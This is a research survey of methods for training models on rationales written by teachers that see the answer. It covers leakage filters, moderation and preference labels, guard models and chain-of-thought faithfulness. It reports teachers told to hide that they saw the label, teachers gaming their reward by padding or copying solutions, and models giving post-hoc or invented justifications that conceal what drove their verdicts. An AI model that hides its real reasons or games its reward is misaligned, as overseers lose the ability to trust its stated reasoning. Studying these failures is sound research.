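Sampling often fails when $p$ is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model make 64 attempts at each problem from AIME 2025, and it found no correct rationale for about 13% of the hard ones. More sampling also improved their students only slightly. Going from 30 to 128 attempts per training problem raised a 14-billion-parameter student's average over five tests from 49.3% to 50.8%. The questions that drop out need methods the teacher rarely uses, so the training set favours what the teacher already does well.

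The few rationales that pass the correctness filter on very hard questions are also less trustworthy. A teacher that guesses at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers has about a 6% chance of getting the right one at least once in 64 attempts, and the filter will keep any attempt that does. On a four-option question, 64 random guesses will almost certainly include the right answer.

### Hints for hard questions, followed by a filter

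*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) shows the model the label only when sampling fails, and then filters what the model writes. The models read security reports and assign standard identifiers, such as the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. One catalogue has 944 weakness types, many of them rare, so a model may never produce the right one. During reinforcement learning, the model makes eight attempts at each question, so it needs a success rate of about 31% per attempt to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

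Their method, MinervaRL, adds a second loop to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The model makes its eight attempts from the question alone and learns from them as usual.
2. If none is fully correct, the question joins a waiting list, together with a prompt that reveals the label.
3. Every ten training steps, a slowly updated copy of the model writes four rationales for each question on the list.
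4. Several filters remove bad rationales, and at most one per question survives.
5. The model trains on up to 256 survivors, paired with the original questions, at a twentieth of the usual learning rate.

The label-revealing prompt calls for a short piece of reasoning that "would justify selecting the correct label(s)". It also includes an instruction not to say or imply that anyone provided the answer, and lists phrases to avoid, such as "given the answer". This combines a suppression prompt with an instruction much like the one that did the most harm in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so the method depends heavily on its filters.

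The first filter checks the answer. The next ones search for leakage phrases, very short reasoning, repetition, and reasoning that shares too few words with the task. The word-overlap check also counts words from the label's official description, so a rationale that merely paraphrases that description passes more easily.

Finally, a small neural network estimates whether the rationale is good. It reads the rationale but not the question, and was trained on examples judged by a language model. On held-out examples it agreed with the judge 82.6% of the time. It accepted 1,206 of 6,400 bad rationales, and 61.2% of those involved leakage. One of them explained how a certain kind of malware survives a restart, then reached its answer by "considering the provided techniques". A filter that misses such open leakage will also miss rationales that depend on the label without showing it in their wording.

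MinervaRL scored an average of 4.3 points higher than reinforcement learning alone across four models and twelve security tests. Individual models gained between 0.4 and 6.4 points. In a timing test, the extra loop made training take 39.3% longer. Alam and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B with parts of the method removed.

| Training method | Average over 12 tests |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 8 attempts | 56.0 |
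| Reinforcement learning, 12 attempts | 53.9 |
| Second loop with bare answers instead of rationales | 57.8 |
| Second loop with unfiltered rationales | 57.8 |
| Second loop without the neural filter | 57.7 |
| Full MinervaRL | 60.2 |

Unfiltered rationales did no better than answers alone, and the phrase search and other simple checks did not help without the neural filter. The neural filter therefore looks important despite its mistakes, but each row is a single training run. Four extra attempts should hardly make a model worse, so the 2.1-point drop in the second row suggests that scores vary between runs by about as much as the filter appears to add.

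### Repairing a failed attempt partway through

On the hardest problems, Zhang and colleagues' method, HEAL, cuts a failed attempt where the teacher's uncertainty rises sharply and has the teacher write 20 continuations with the label in view. To place the cut, HEAL splits the attempt into steps, computes the teacher's average entropy in each, and cuts just before the largest rise from one step to the next. It searches only the first third of the attempt because an early mistake in the plan tends to ruin everything after it, whereas later jumps in entropy often reflect slips in calculation.

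Cutting at a random point instead lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's five-test average from 58.9% to 56.1%. Leaving out the repairs lowered it to 54.4%. So the cutting point seems to matter, and repairing at a random point may still be better than no repair.

The label can steer everything after the cut, so HEAL also scores each finished rationale for suspicious leaps. For step $s_t$, question $x$ and label $y$, the score is

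$$R_t = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}{\mathrm{NLL}(y \mid x, s_{\le t}) + 0.01}$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is high when the teacher, without the label, assigns the step a low probability. The denominator is the negative log-probability of the label after that step, which is close to zero when the label is almost certain. The ratio is therefore highest for an improbable step that makes the label almost certain.

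In the divisibility question, to use invented numbers, a routine early step might have a perplexity of 2 and leave the label's negative log-probability at 4. Dividing the first by the second gives a score of about 0.5. Listing the six multiples of 15 and subtracting might have the same perplexity but lower the label's negative log-probability to 0.06, for a score of 33. Subtracting 6 "because that leaves 47" would make the label just as likely, but with a perplexity of 8 it would score 133.

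A rationale's score is its highest peak, excluding the last two steps, where a conclusion is expected. HEAL discards the highest-scoring fifth of the answer-conditioned rationales. Unlike a phrase search, this can catch a leap that reads smoothly. But perplexity averages over all the words in a step, so one number chosen to fit the label barely raises it if the rest of the sentence is predictable. And once a rationale has stated the answer, the denominator stays tiny, so even genuine checking can score high. The filter is probably good at catching early answers but also discards some rationales that reached the answer quickly and legitimately.

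Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 audit 30 rationales from each source, looking for invalid reasoning and for shortcuts that relied on the answer.

| Source | Rationales with serious problems |
|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 1 of 30 |
| Label shown from the start, before filtering | 5 of 30 |
| Label shown from the start, after filtering | 2 of 30 |
| Repaired partway, before filtering | 8 of 30 |
| Repaired partway, after filtering | 3 of 30 |
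| Discarded by the filter | 17 of 30 |

The filter clearly does better than chance, although 13 of the 30 rationales it discarded were acceptable. The samples are small, and the judge can rely only on what appears in the text. The same limit applies to Lee and colleagues' simpler repairs, which either drop rationales that state the answer early or remove the answer line.

*Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) gives software-engineering agents a hint derived from the label instead of the label itself. The method compares an agent's failed attempts with the known answer and turns the difference into a high-level hint, which the agent sees when it tries again. The paper describes the new attempts as on-policy, meaning that the agent produces them itself. But the agent produces them with the hint, which it won't have in use. A hint that names the decisive step would bring back much of the original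 mismatch between training and use.

### Training a teacher to explain

A filter can only choose among the rationales that a teacher writes. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train the teacher to write better ones. Their teacher gets both the question and a full solution and only has to explain how to get from one to the other, so even a small model that fails most of the problems can learn the task.

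The reward comes from a second model that plays the student. Leaving out two small terms, the reward for a rationale $r$ is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x, r, y_{<j}) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|r|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y, r_{<t})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big)$$

where $y$ is the solution, $p$ is the student, $q$ is the teacher with the solution in view, and $\lambda$ is 3. The first part is high when the explanation makes the solution probable for the student. The second penalises the teacher for steps that the student, knowing only the question and the explanation so far, would find implausible. These are close relatives of the two terms in the variational bound.

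The two omitted terms give a little extra weight to the worst single token in each part. Without them, the teacher learned to dilute the penalty for a hard step by padding its explanations, which grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's.

Cetin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter teacher on fewer than 17,000 maths and coding problems, using one machine with eight GPUs. They then trained students on its explanations without any clean-up. They compared these explanations with rationales for the same problems from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times larger. Other developers had filtered and tidied the DeepSeek-R1 rationales. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

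| Source of rationales | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, tidied | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| Trained 7B teacher | 49.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained 7B teacher, no KL penalty | 34.1% | not tested |

In the last row, training without the KL penalty let the teacher earn its reward by repeating the solution, and the student ended up worse than before training. A good explanation has to make the answer probable, but the student model must also assign its steps a reasonable probability without seeing the solution.

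The trained teacher's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less certain. For the smaller student, the lead on AIME is a single problem. With only 1,000 training examples, the lead was larger, at 5.1 points for the smaller student and 5.8 for the larger one, so luck is a less likely explanation. But the teacher was first trained briefly on DeepSeek-R1's rationales, and the student that supplied the reward had also trained on them, so some of the teacher's success may come from DeepSeek-R1.

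A comparison with an answer-blind teacher of the same size has a similar problem. The researchers trained a 7B model to solve problems by ordinary reinforcement learning, used its rationales to train a student, and then gave that student further reinforcement learning. The student reached 38.6%, or 43.9% when GPT-4.1 mini tidied the rationales first. A student that started from the explaining teacher's output reached 50.5%. The gap is large, but the answer-blind teacher seems not to have had the explaining teacher's warm-up, so seeing the solution may not account for all of it.

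Developers may not need to train the teacher, because they can use the reward to filter its rationales instead. Before any reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by the reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. Higher-ranked explanations produced better students, with a correlation of over 0.89. The top-ranked set gave 90% of the improvement that DeepSeek-R1's rationales did. This filter takes into account how probable every step is under the student model.

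The skill also seems to carry over to new tasks. Without further training, the teacher explained solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. A student trained on those explanations did better than a model trained on the puzzle with reinforcement learning.

### Searching for reasoning that fits a good answer

For open-ended writing, which has no correctness filter, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, start from a good piece of writing and search for a plan that could have led to it. They look for the reasoning $z$ that minimises

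$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, z)$$

which is the perplexity of the finished text $y$ given the request $x$ and the reasoning.

A language model first drafts the reasoning. The search then revises the draft one segment at a time. For each segment, the model writes alternatives using the request, the finished text and the rest of the reasoning as context. The search keeps whichever version, old or new, makes the finished text most probable, so the text's perplexity never rises. It stops when the perplexity is low enough or it reaches the limit on rounds. This stage requires no training, but the search must score every candidate against the whole text.

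For a given request and text, lower perplexity means higher probabilistic anchoring, which Peng and colleagues treat as a warning sign. If minimizing perplexity were the only goal, the best "reasoning" would be a copy of the finished text. Cetin and colleagues' teacher did this without its KL penalty. Here, the main protection is an instruction not to copy.

Rationales that depend on the answer probably do less harm in fiction, though. A plan can name the hero Hiro without deriving the name, because a writer is free to choose it. A student that learns to do the same will choose its own names, and no single name is correct.

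Wang and colleagues made 20,000 of these plans, mixed them with ordinary reasoning data on subjects such as maths and code, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model. It averaged 71.8 across the six areas of WritingBench, a test of professional and creative writing scored by other language models. A model trained on the first drafts of the plans scored 68.0, and one trained without any of the new data scored 62.7. Refining the plans by search therefore added 3.8 points. The rest of the gain comes from the drafts and the writing samples together, since the lowest-scoring model saw neither.

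The prompts also encouraged phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Removing these lowered the score for literature and arts from 70.6 to 62.0 but made much less difference in most other areas. Invented hesitation may be more useful in literature than in a diagnosis because someone can change their mind about a plot without new evidence.

### Letting a copy with the answer score the student's text

On-policy self-distillation does not use rationales written by an informed teacher. The student writes without seeing the answer, and a copy of the same model, given privileged context such as the label or a worked solution, only scores the student's tokens. *ReTeach* (Tang, Li and Yu, 2026) describes a version that swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence shown earlier. Training adjusts only the student, with the informed copy held fixed during each update. The method takes little compute because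 the copy only scores text and doesn't generate any. It also gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole attempt.

The student has no early answer to copy, but it can still learn to imitate the teacher's hindsight. For example, if the student has written "There are 53 in total, but we must take off" and its prediction for the next word is uncertain, the copy that is given the answer, 47, will favour "6". A useful teacher would favour "the multiples of 15", but the objective doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of guidance. The student therefore learns to give a number with high confidence when it should still be counting.

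Kaur and colleagues found that students trained this way check and hedge less, which fits this account. The evidence that such training harms performance on unfamiliar tasks is weaker. Tang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems from one collection and tested it on three competitions outside that collection. The untrained model averaged 62.9%. Self-distillation from a teacher shown a worked solution reached 63.8%, and ordinary reinforcement learning reached 64.3%. A hybrid that also showed the teacher the answer, but used the teacher's probabilities only to scale the reinforcement signal for each token, reached 64.4%. None of these methods lowered the model's average, but the gains are small, and competition maths is fairly close to the training material.

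ReTeach does not give the teacher the answer. When the student fails, the teacher reads the failed attempt, writes a reflection on what went wrong and attempts the problem. A program checks the new answer and returns only whether it is right. The cycle repeats until the teacher succeeds or runs out of rounds. The failed attempts and the last reflection then serve as the privileged context for scoring the student's original attempt.

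ReTeach averaged 65.6% on the three competitions. Over six tests that also covered science questions and the use of software tools, it averaged 65.5%, against 64.1% for reinforcement learning and 63.9% for the hybrid that sees the answer. Results often varied by about a point between runs, so the lead is modest, but a teacher without the answer did no worse than the teachers that had it. The method takes more computation than reading alone, because the teacher must write every reflection and retry. If the model fails on every retry, nothing confirms that its reflections lead toward the right answer, so the hardest questions remain a problem for this method too.

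## Rationales for moderation, preference and classification labels

A correct final answer is fairly good evidence of sound reasoning when a question has a thousand possible answers, but weaker evidence when it has only two. Many labels have only two possible values, such as whether a moderator keeps or removes a comment, or which of two chatbot replies an annotator prefers. These labels are also judgements, so there may be no derivation for the teacher to recover.

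### What the correctness filter does with two options

When a task has only two possible answers, a random guess passes a correctness filter half the time. Zelikman and colleagues warned that such tasks produce many poor rationales, and they left open the problem of filtering them out.

Suppose an answer-blind teacher can properly judge a share $a$ of the examples and guesses the rest at random among $k$ options. Guesses then make up this share of the rationales that pass:

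$$\frac{(1-a)/k}{a + (1-a)/k}$$

If $a$ is 40%, the share is about 0.15% with 1,000 options, 23% with five and 43% with two. Repeated sampling makes this worse. Four random guesses between two options include at least one right answer 94% of the time, so a developer who keeps the first rationale that reaches the right answer will get one for almost every example, whether or not the teacher could judge it.

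Filtering also works poorly when labels are uneven. If moderators keep 95% of comments and the teacher model's rationales always favor keeping the comment, 95% of them pass the filter. The filter discards every rationale for the comments that moderators removed, which are the most important examples for training a moderation model.

A developer could set a stricter rule and require at least seven correct answers in eight attempts, which a pure guesser achieves only 3.5% of the time. This would help a little, but it would also drop most borderline cases, and a teacher with a consistent bias would still pass whenever its bias matched the label. Withholding the label therefore gives less protection here than it does in mathematics.

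### A moderation label that could go either way

Suppose a site removes comments that encourage violence against a person. Below a report on a lost football match, someone writes, "If that referee ever drinks in our pub again, somebody should teach him a lesson." A teacher that sees the label "remove" might write:

> The comment is about a specific person and mentions a place where people could find him. "Teach him a lesson" is a common euphemism for a beating, and "somebody should" invites readers to carry it out. The comment encourages violence, so the site should remove it.

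If we flip the label to "keep", the same teacher might write:

> This is a frustrated fan exaggerating after a defeat. "Teach him a lesson" doesn't name a violent act, and the whole remark is hypothetical. The writer doesn't announce a plan or ask anyone in particular to do anything. The remark expresses anger but doesn't encourage violence, so the site should keep it.

Both rationales quote the comment accurately and give the verdict last, and each passes the filter for its own label. The teacher can defend the wrong label without saying anything false, by changing which features of the comment it mentions and how it interprets them. In the divisibility example, a wrong label forces the teacher into a checkable error. A student trained on rationales like these two can learn to justify a verdict without learning how to decide which verdict is right.

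The moderator may not have considered any of these points. A written policy can supply some of the missing reasoning, for example by stating whether euphemisms count as encouragement. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo model write rationales for 34 Chinese datasets, on tasks such as detecting an author's stance or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Adding written criteria for each label, similar to a written policy, made the rationales more complete and more faithful to the text, but also longer and more alike. The researchers used criteria for only a fifth of the examples.

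In another test, the teacher received the questions "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?" with the wrong label, "unmatched". It wrote in its rationale that both questions ask for the meaning of a word, but that some contexts might require a more explicit expression, so the questions don't match. It's easy to see that this argument is strained, but only because the right answer is so clear.

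Teachers don't always argue for a wrong label when given one. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) studied indirect replies, such as answering "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?", which implies yes. They wanted arguments for both the right and wrong readings, but GPT-4o mini usually argued for the right one even when given the wrong label. They suspected that the model's safety training was responsible, and had a linguist write 50 templates of mistaken reasoning instead. A teacher that argues against its given label may therefore have found a labelling error, though this kind of disagreement seems much less likely to reveal errors in borderline cases like the referee comment.

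### Label-shown rationales that look independent

Two annotators scored samples of Shi and colleagues' rationales from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and showing the teacher the label raised the scores substantially. But one of those qualities was how well the rationale justified the label, so a fluent argument for a label given in advance would score well.

Explicit leakage was rare. The researchers searched for phrases such as "supports the given label", found about 50 such rationales in 10,000 (0.5%), and had annotators delete or rewrite the sentences concerned. But a phrase search would have missed both rationales about the referee.

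*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared rationales written with and without the label. The task is to decide whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". The label combines several annotators' votes, so it may not reflect any one person's reasoning. Four teacher models explained the labels they were given and also judged images without seeing the label. The two kinds of rationale were 91.6% similar on a measure of meaning and 40.3% on a measure of shared word sequences.

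The comparison includes only cases in which the teacher reached the right verdict unaided, a limit the researchers acknowledge. The label had least to change in these cases. When a teacher would otherwise have reached the opposite verdict, the label has to change at least the conclusion. The 91.6% is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two rationales for opposite verdicts would be. The two referee rationales discuss the same comment and quote the same phrase, so they might also score high.

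In a second test, the researchers edited images to weaken the evidence cited in a rationale written with the label shown. The teacher's confidence in its verdict fell in 74.5% of cases, compared with 53.5% for irrelevant edits. The cited evidence seems to have mattered to the teachers' judgements, but this test also used only images that the teachers had judged correctly.

Students trained on rationales from teachers given the label did about as well as students trained on labels alone. Across four students, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) was 72.5% to 75.7% with rationales and 72.1% to 74.6% without. No student was trained on rationales that the same teachers wrote without the label, so the leakage penalty is unknown. The maths-trained students in the earlier experiments also showed no penalty on multiple-choice tests.

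The teachers' prompts covered evidence both for and against persuasiveness, and both the whole scene and its details. With the same amount of data, training on a mixture of these perspectives raised balanced accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points over the best set that varied only one kind of perspective. Asking a moderation teacher for the best argument against the recorded verdict would be an easy way to make its rationales less one-sided, though the gain may be small.

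### Preference labels and reward models

Developers use preference labels to train reward models, which judge a chatbot's replies and so guide its training. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to compare two replies and explain its verdict before giving it. They tried three kinds of training:

- **Filtered:** the model trained on its own label-free rationales that reached the annotators' verdict.
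- **Contrastive:** it also trained on label-free rationales that reached the wrong verdict, as examples to avoid.
- **Label-shown:** the prompt revealed the winner and asked the model to explain why that reply was better.

They repeated the experiment with two training sets, UltraFeedback (general requests) and UltraInteract (mathematics, code and logic). They tested each model on held-out pairs from its training set and on RewardBench, a separate test for reward models. These are the scores after three rounds, using the majority verdict from 32 attempts.

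| Training | UltraFeedback, held-out | UltraFeedback, RewardBench | UltraInteract, held-out | UltraInteract, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 67.4% | 77.1% | 80.1% | 72.0% |
| Contrastive | 73.6% | 82.6% | 90.2% | 79.2% |
| Label-shown | 73.2% | 69.5% | 90.8% | 58.2% |

Training on rationales generated with the label shown matched the best label-free method on held-out pairs. But on RewardBench it scored 13 points lower with one training set and 21 points lower with the other, and it fell below the untrained model. Its RewardBench score dropped with each round, from 75.8% to 71.9% to 69.5% with UltraFeedback and from 68.6% to 61.4% to 58.2% with UltraInteract.

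The label may not be the main cause. The label-shown model was trained with a learning rate 20 times that of the other two, which alone could cause overfitting. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the rationales were too unlike the model's own writing, and some of their other results support this. A student trained only on filtered rationales from GPT-4, which had not seen the labels, scored just 70.5% on RewardBench. Another student started from filtered rationales by a larger Llama model and then trained on its own rationales, and its score fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over three rounds. A model can therefore do poorly on new data without any leakage.

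### Safety classifiers that reason

Guard models check whether a prompt or a chatbot's reply is harmful. According to *RSafe* (2025), open models such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma learned by supervised fine-tuning based on explicit safety policies, while some newer guard models reason before they decide. In *GuardReasoner* (2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues trained one of these reasoning models on 127,000 examples containing 460,000 reasoning steps, then trained it further on hard cases. They report that their eight-billion-parameter model beat Llama Guard 3 by an average of 20.8 F1 points across 13 benchmarks, and GPT-4o with a reasoning prompt by 5.7. F1 accounts for both missed violations and false alarms.

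These comparisons are between complete systems with different training data, so they don't show how much the reasoning contributed or whether seeing labels would help or harm the teacher. CrowdStrike's alert classifier did train on rationales generated with the label shown, but tests of it didn't settle that question either.

### Putting the rationale after the label

A student can also learn to give its verdict first and explain it afterwards. If $s$ is the student's probability, $x$ the input, $y$ the label and $r$ the rationale, the two orders train different things:

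$$\underbrace{s(r \mid x)\; s(y \mid x, r)}_{\text{rationale first}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{s(y \mid x)\; s(r \mid x, y)}_{\text{label first}}$$

A teacher given the label writes $r$ from both $x$ and $y$. If the label comes before the rationale in the student's output, the student also learns to write $r$ from both, so a line such as "The answer is B because" no longer teaches it to guess. But the rationale then can't help the student choose the label, and if the label is wrong, the student will probably still write a rationale supporting it.

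Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared putting the rationale before the label with putting it after, on three multiple-choice commonsense datasets. A seven-billion-parameter teacher wrote a rationale for each example given its label, and three smaller students (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B) trained on the results. Students did better with the label first in all nine comparisons, by an average of 3.3 points. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% with no rationales, 67.2% with the rationale first and 70.9% with the label first.

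With the label first, the gain didn't depend on coherent reasoning. Shuffling the words of each rationale lowered GPT-2's CommonsenseQA score to 34.6% when the rationale came first, but only to 69.6% when the label came first. A few important words after the label worked as well as the full rationale. For instance, in "bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds", the word "strength" may help the student connect the question to its answer even if the sentence is scrambled.

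This is good evidence about where to put a rationale written with the label shown, but weaker evidence on whether small students benefit from reasoning first. One of the printed rationales begins "The answer is B", so a student that copies it gives its answer before reasoning, even in the rationale-first condition. The researchers didn't test rationales written without the label, which might have worked better when placed before the answer.

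Shi and colleagues also found that, on average across five language-understanding tasks, training on labels alone worked best, followed by label-first training and then rationale-first training.

| Student size | Labels alone | Rationale first | Label first | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.4% | 61.3% | 68.1% | 77.0% |
| 7 billion | 88.5% | 80.0% | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| 32 billion | 91.4% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 91.8% |

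The method in the last column treats predicting the label and writing the rationale as separate tasks and averages the training loss within each, so the label gets as much weight as the whole rationale. Ordinary training averages the loss over all tokens, which gives a one-token label about 0.5% of the weight when a 200-token rationale follows it. The separate-task method was the only one that consistently beat training on labels alone.

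The advantage of label-first training over rationale-first training shrank from 6.8 points to 2.9 as student size increased. When students reasoned first, many of their errors came from misreading part of the text, not from faulty logic, and larger models misread less. For a small moderation model, giving the label first seems a sensible default. It also uses less compute, because the model can stop after the label unless someone asks for an explanation.

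### What an overseer can learn from the stated reasons

Someone reviewing a moderation decision can use the model's rationale to understand why it removed a comment only if the rationale is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its verdict. A rationale can be true and convincing without being faithful. For example, a model might remove a comment about a referee because such comments are often abusive, then cite a euphemism in the comment as its reason.

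There is good evidence that models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small instruction-tuned models on four two-option tasks. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason, and found the direction in that activity that separated eventual "yes" answers from "no" answers. They then used this direction to predict answers to new questions, measuring success by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case (0.5 for guessing).

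The AUC was between 0.993 and 0.998 for judging whether social behaviour is acceptable, the task closest to moderation, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning made some models much more accurate on logical deduction, but it made four of the five slightly less accurate on social behaviour. This fits the idea that models work out more of the answer during their reasoning when the problem requires it.

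A predictable answer can still change, so the researchers also pushed the models' activity along the same direction while the models wrote. This flipped answers more often than pushing in random directions did. The altered rationales sometimes included invented facts. For example, one model stated that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its new answer. However, the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly. Answers could also still change in response to the reasoning. On one task, replacing a model's reasoning with a misleading version flipped more than half of its answers. With one reasoning model, the researchers could partly predict the answers but rarely flip them.

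Cox and colleagues also describe two results from 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models can be biased towards "yes" or "no" on pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and then justify the biased answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints in prompts and found that models acknowledged using them less than 20% of the time.

The evidence that rationalised training data causes any of this is much weaker. Cox and colleagues didn't vary the training data in their experiments, and they suggest instead that this happens because working everything out again is inefficient when a model is already confident. In mathematics, student models trained on answer-conditioned rationales picked up some of the habit of answering first, but an early answer in the text is not a measure of faithfulness.

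Lee, Kim and colleagues come closest to a test with judgement labels. Their student models, trained on label-shown rationales, wrote rationales that matched the image better than those of untrained models that reasoned first (79.3% against 61.5%) and supported the verdict about 9 percentage points more often. But on average, weakening the cited evidence was less likely to lower the students' confidence than the untrained models'. Training on label-shown rationales may have taught the students to cite evidence that didn't affect their verdicts. However, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers also made confidence less sensitive to the cited evidence, so label-shown rationales can't be the only cause.

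Training can change how much a rationale reveals. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and tested whether a second model could use the rationale to predict what the first model would answer without the cue. If it couldn't, the first model rewrote the rationale to include how the cue had affected its answer, and was trained on the new version. The second model's score, which balances missed influences against false alarms, rose by 35 points. On more general changes to the question, its accuracy rose by only 2 points, and the gains didn't carry over to cues suggesting that an answer was wrong.

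This is nearly the opposite of a suppression prompt. Training on suppressed rationales doesn't necessarily teach students to hide their reasons, because the student isn't given the label that the teacher's rationale conceals. Its training examples therefore don't show it how to conceal an influence present in its own input. No study here compares the faithfulness of students trained on label-shown and label-free rationales for the same judgements.

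An overseer can check a rationale's facts against the comment and its conclusion against the policy, but neither check shows whether the stated reason affected the verdict. To test that, the overseer can change the evidence the model cited and run the model again. For example, a model might remove a comment about a referee and cite the euphemism "teach him a lesson" as the reason. If it also removes the edited version, "If that referee ever drinks in our pub again, somebody should buy him a pint", the euphemism was probably not the reason.
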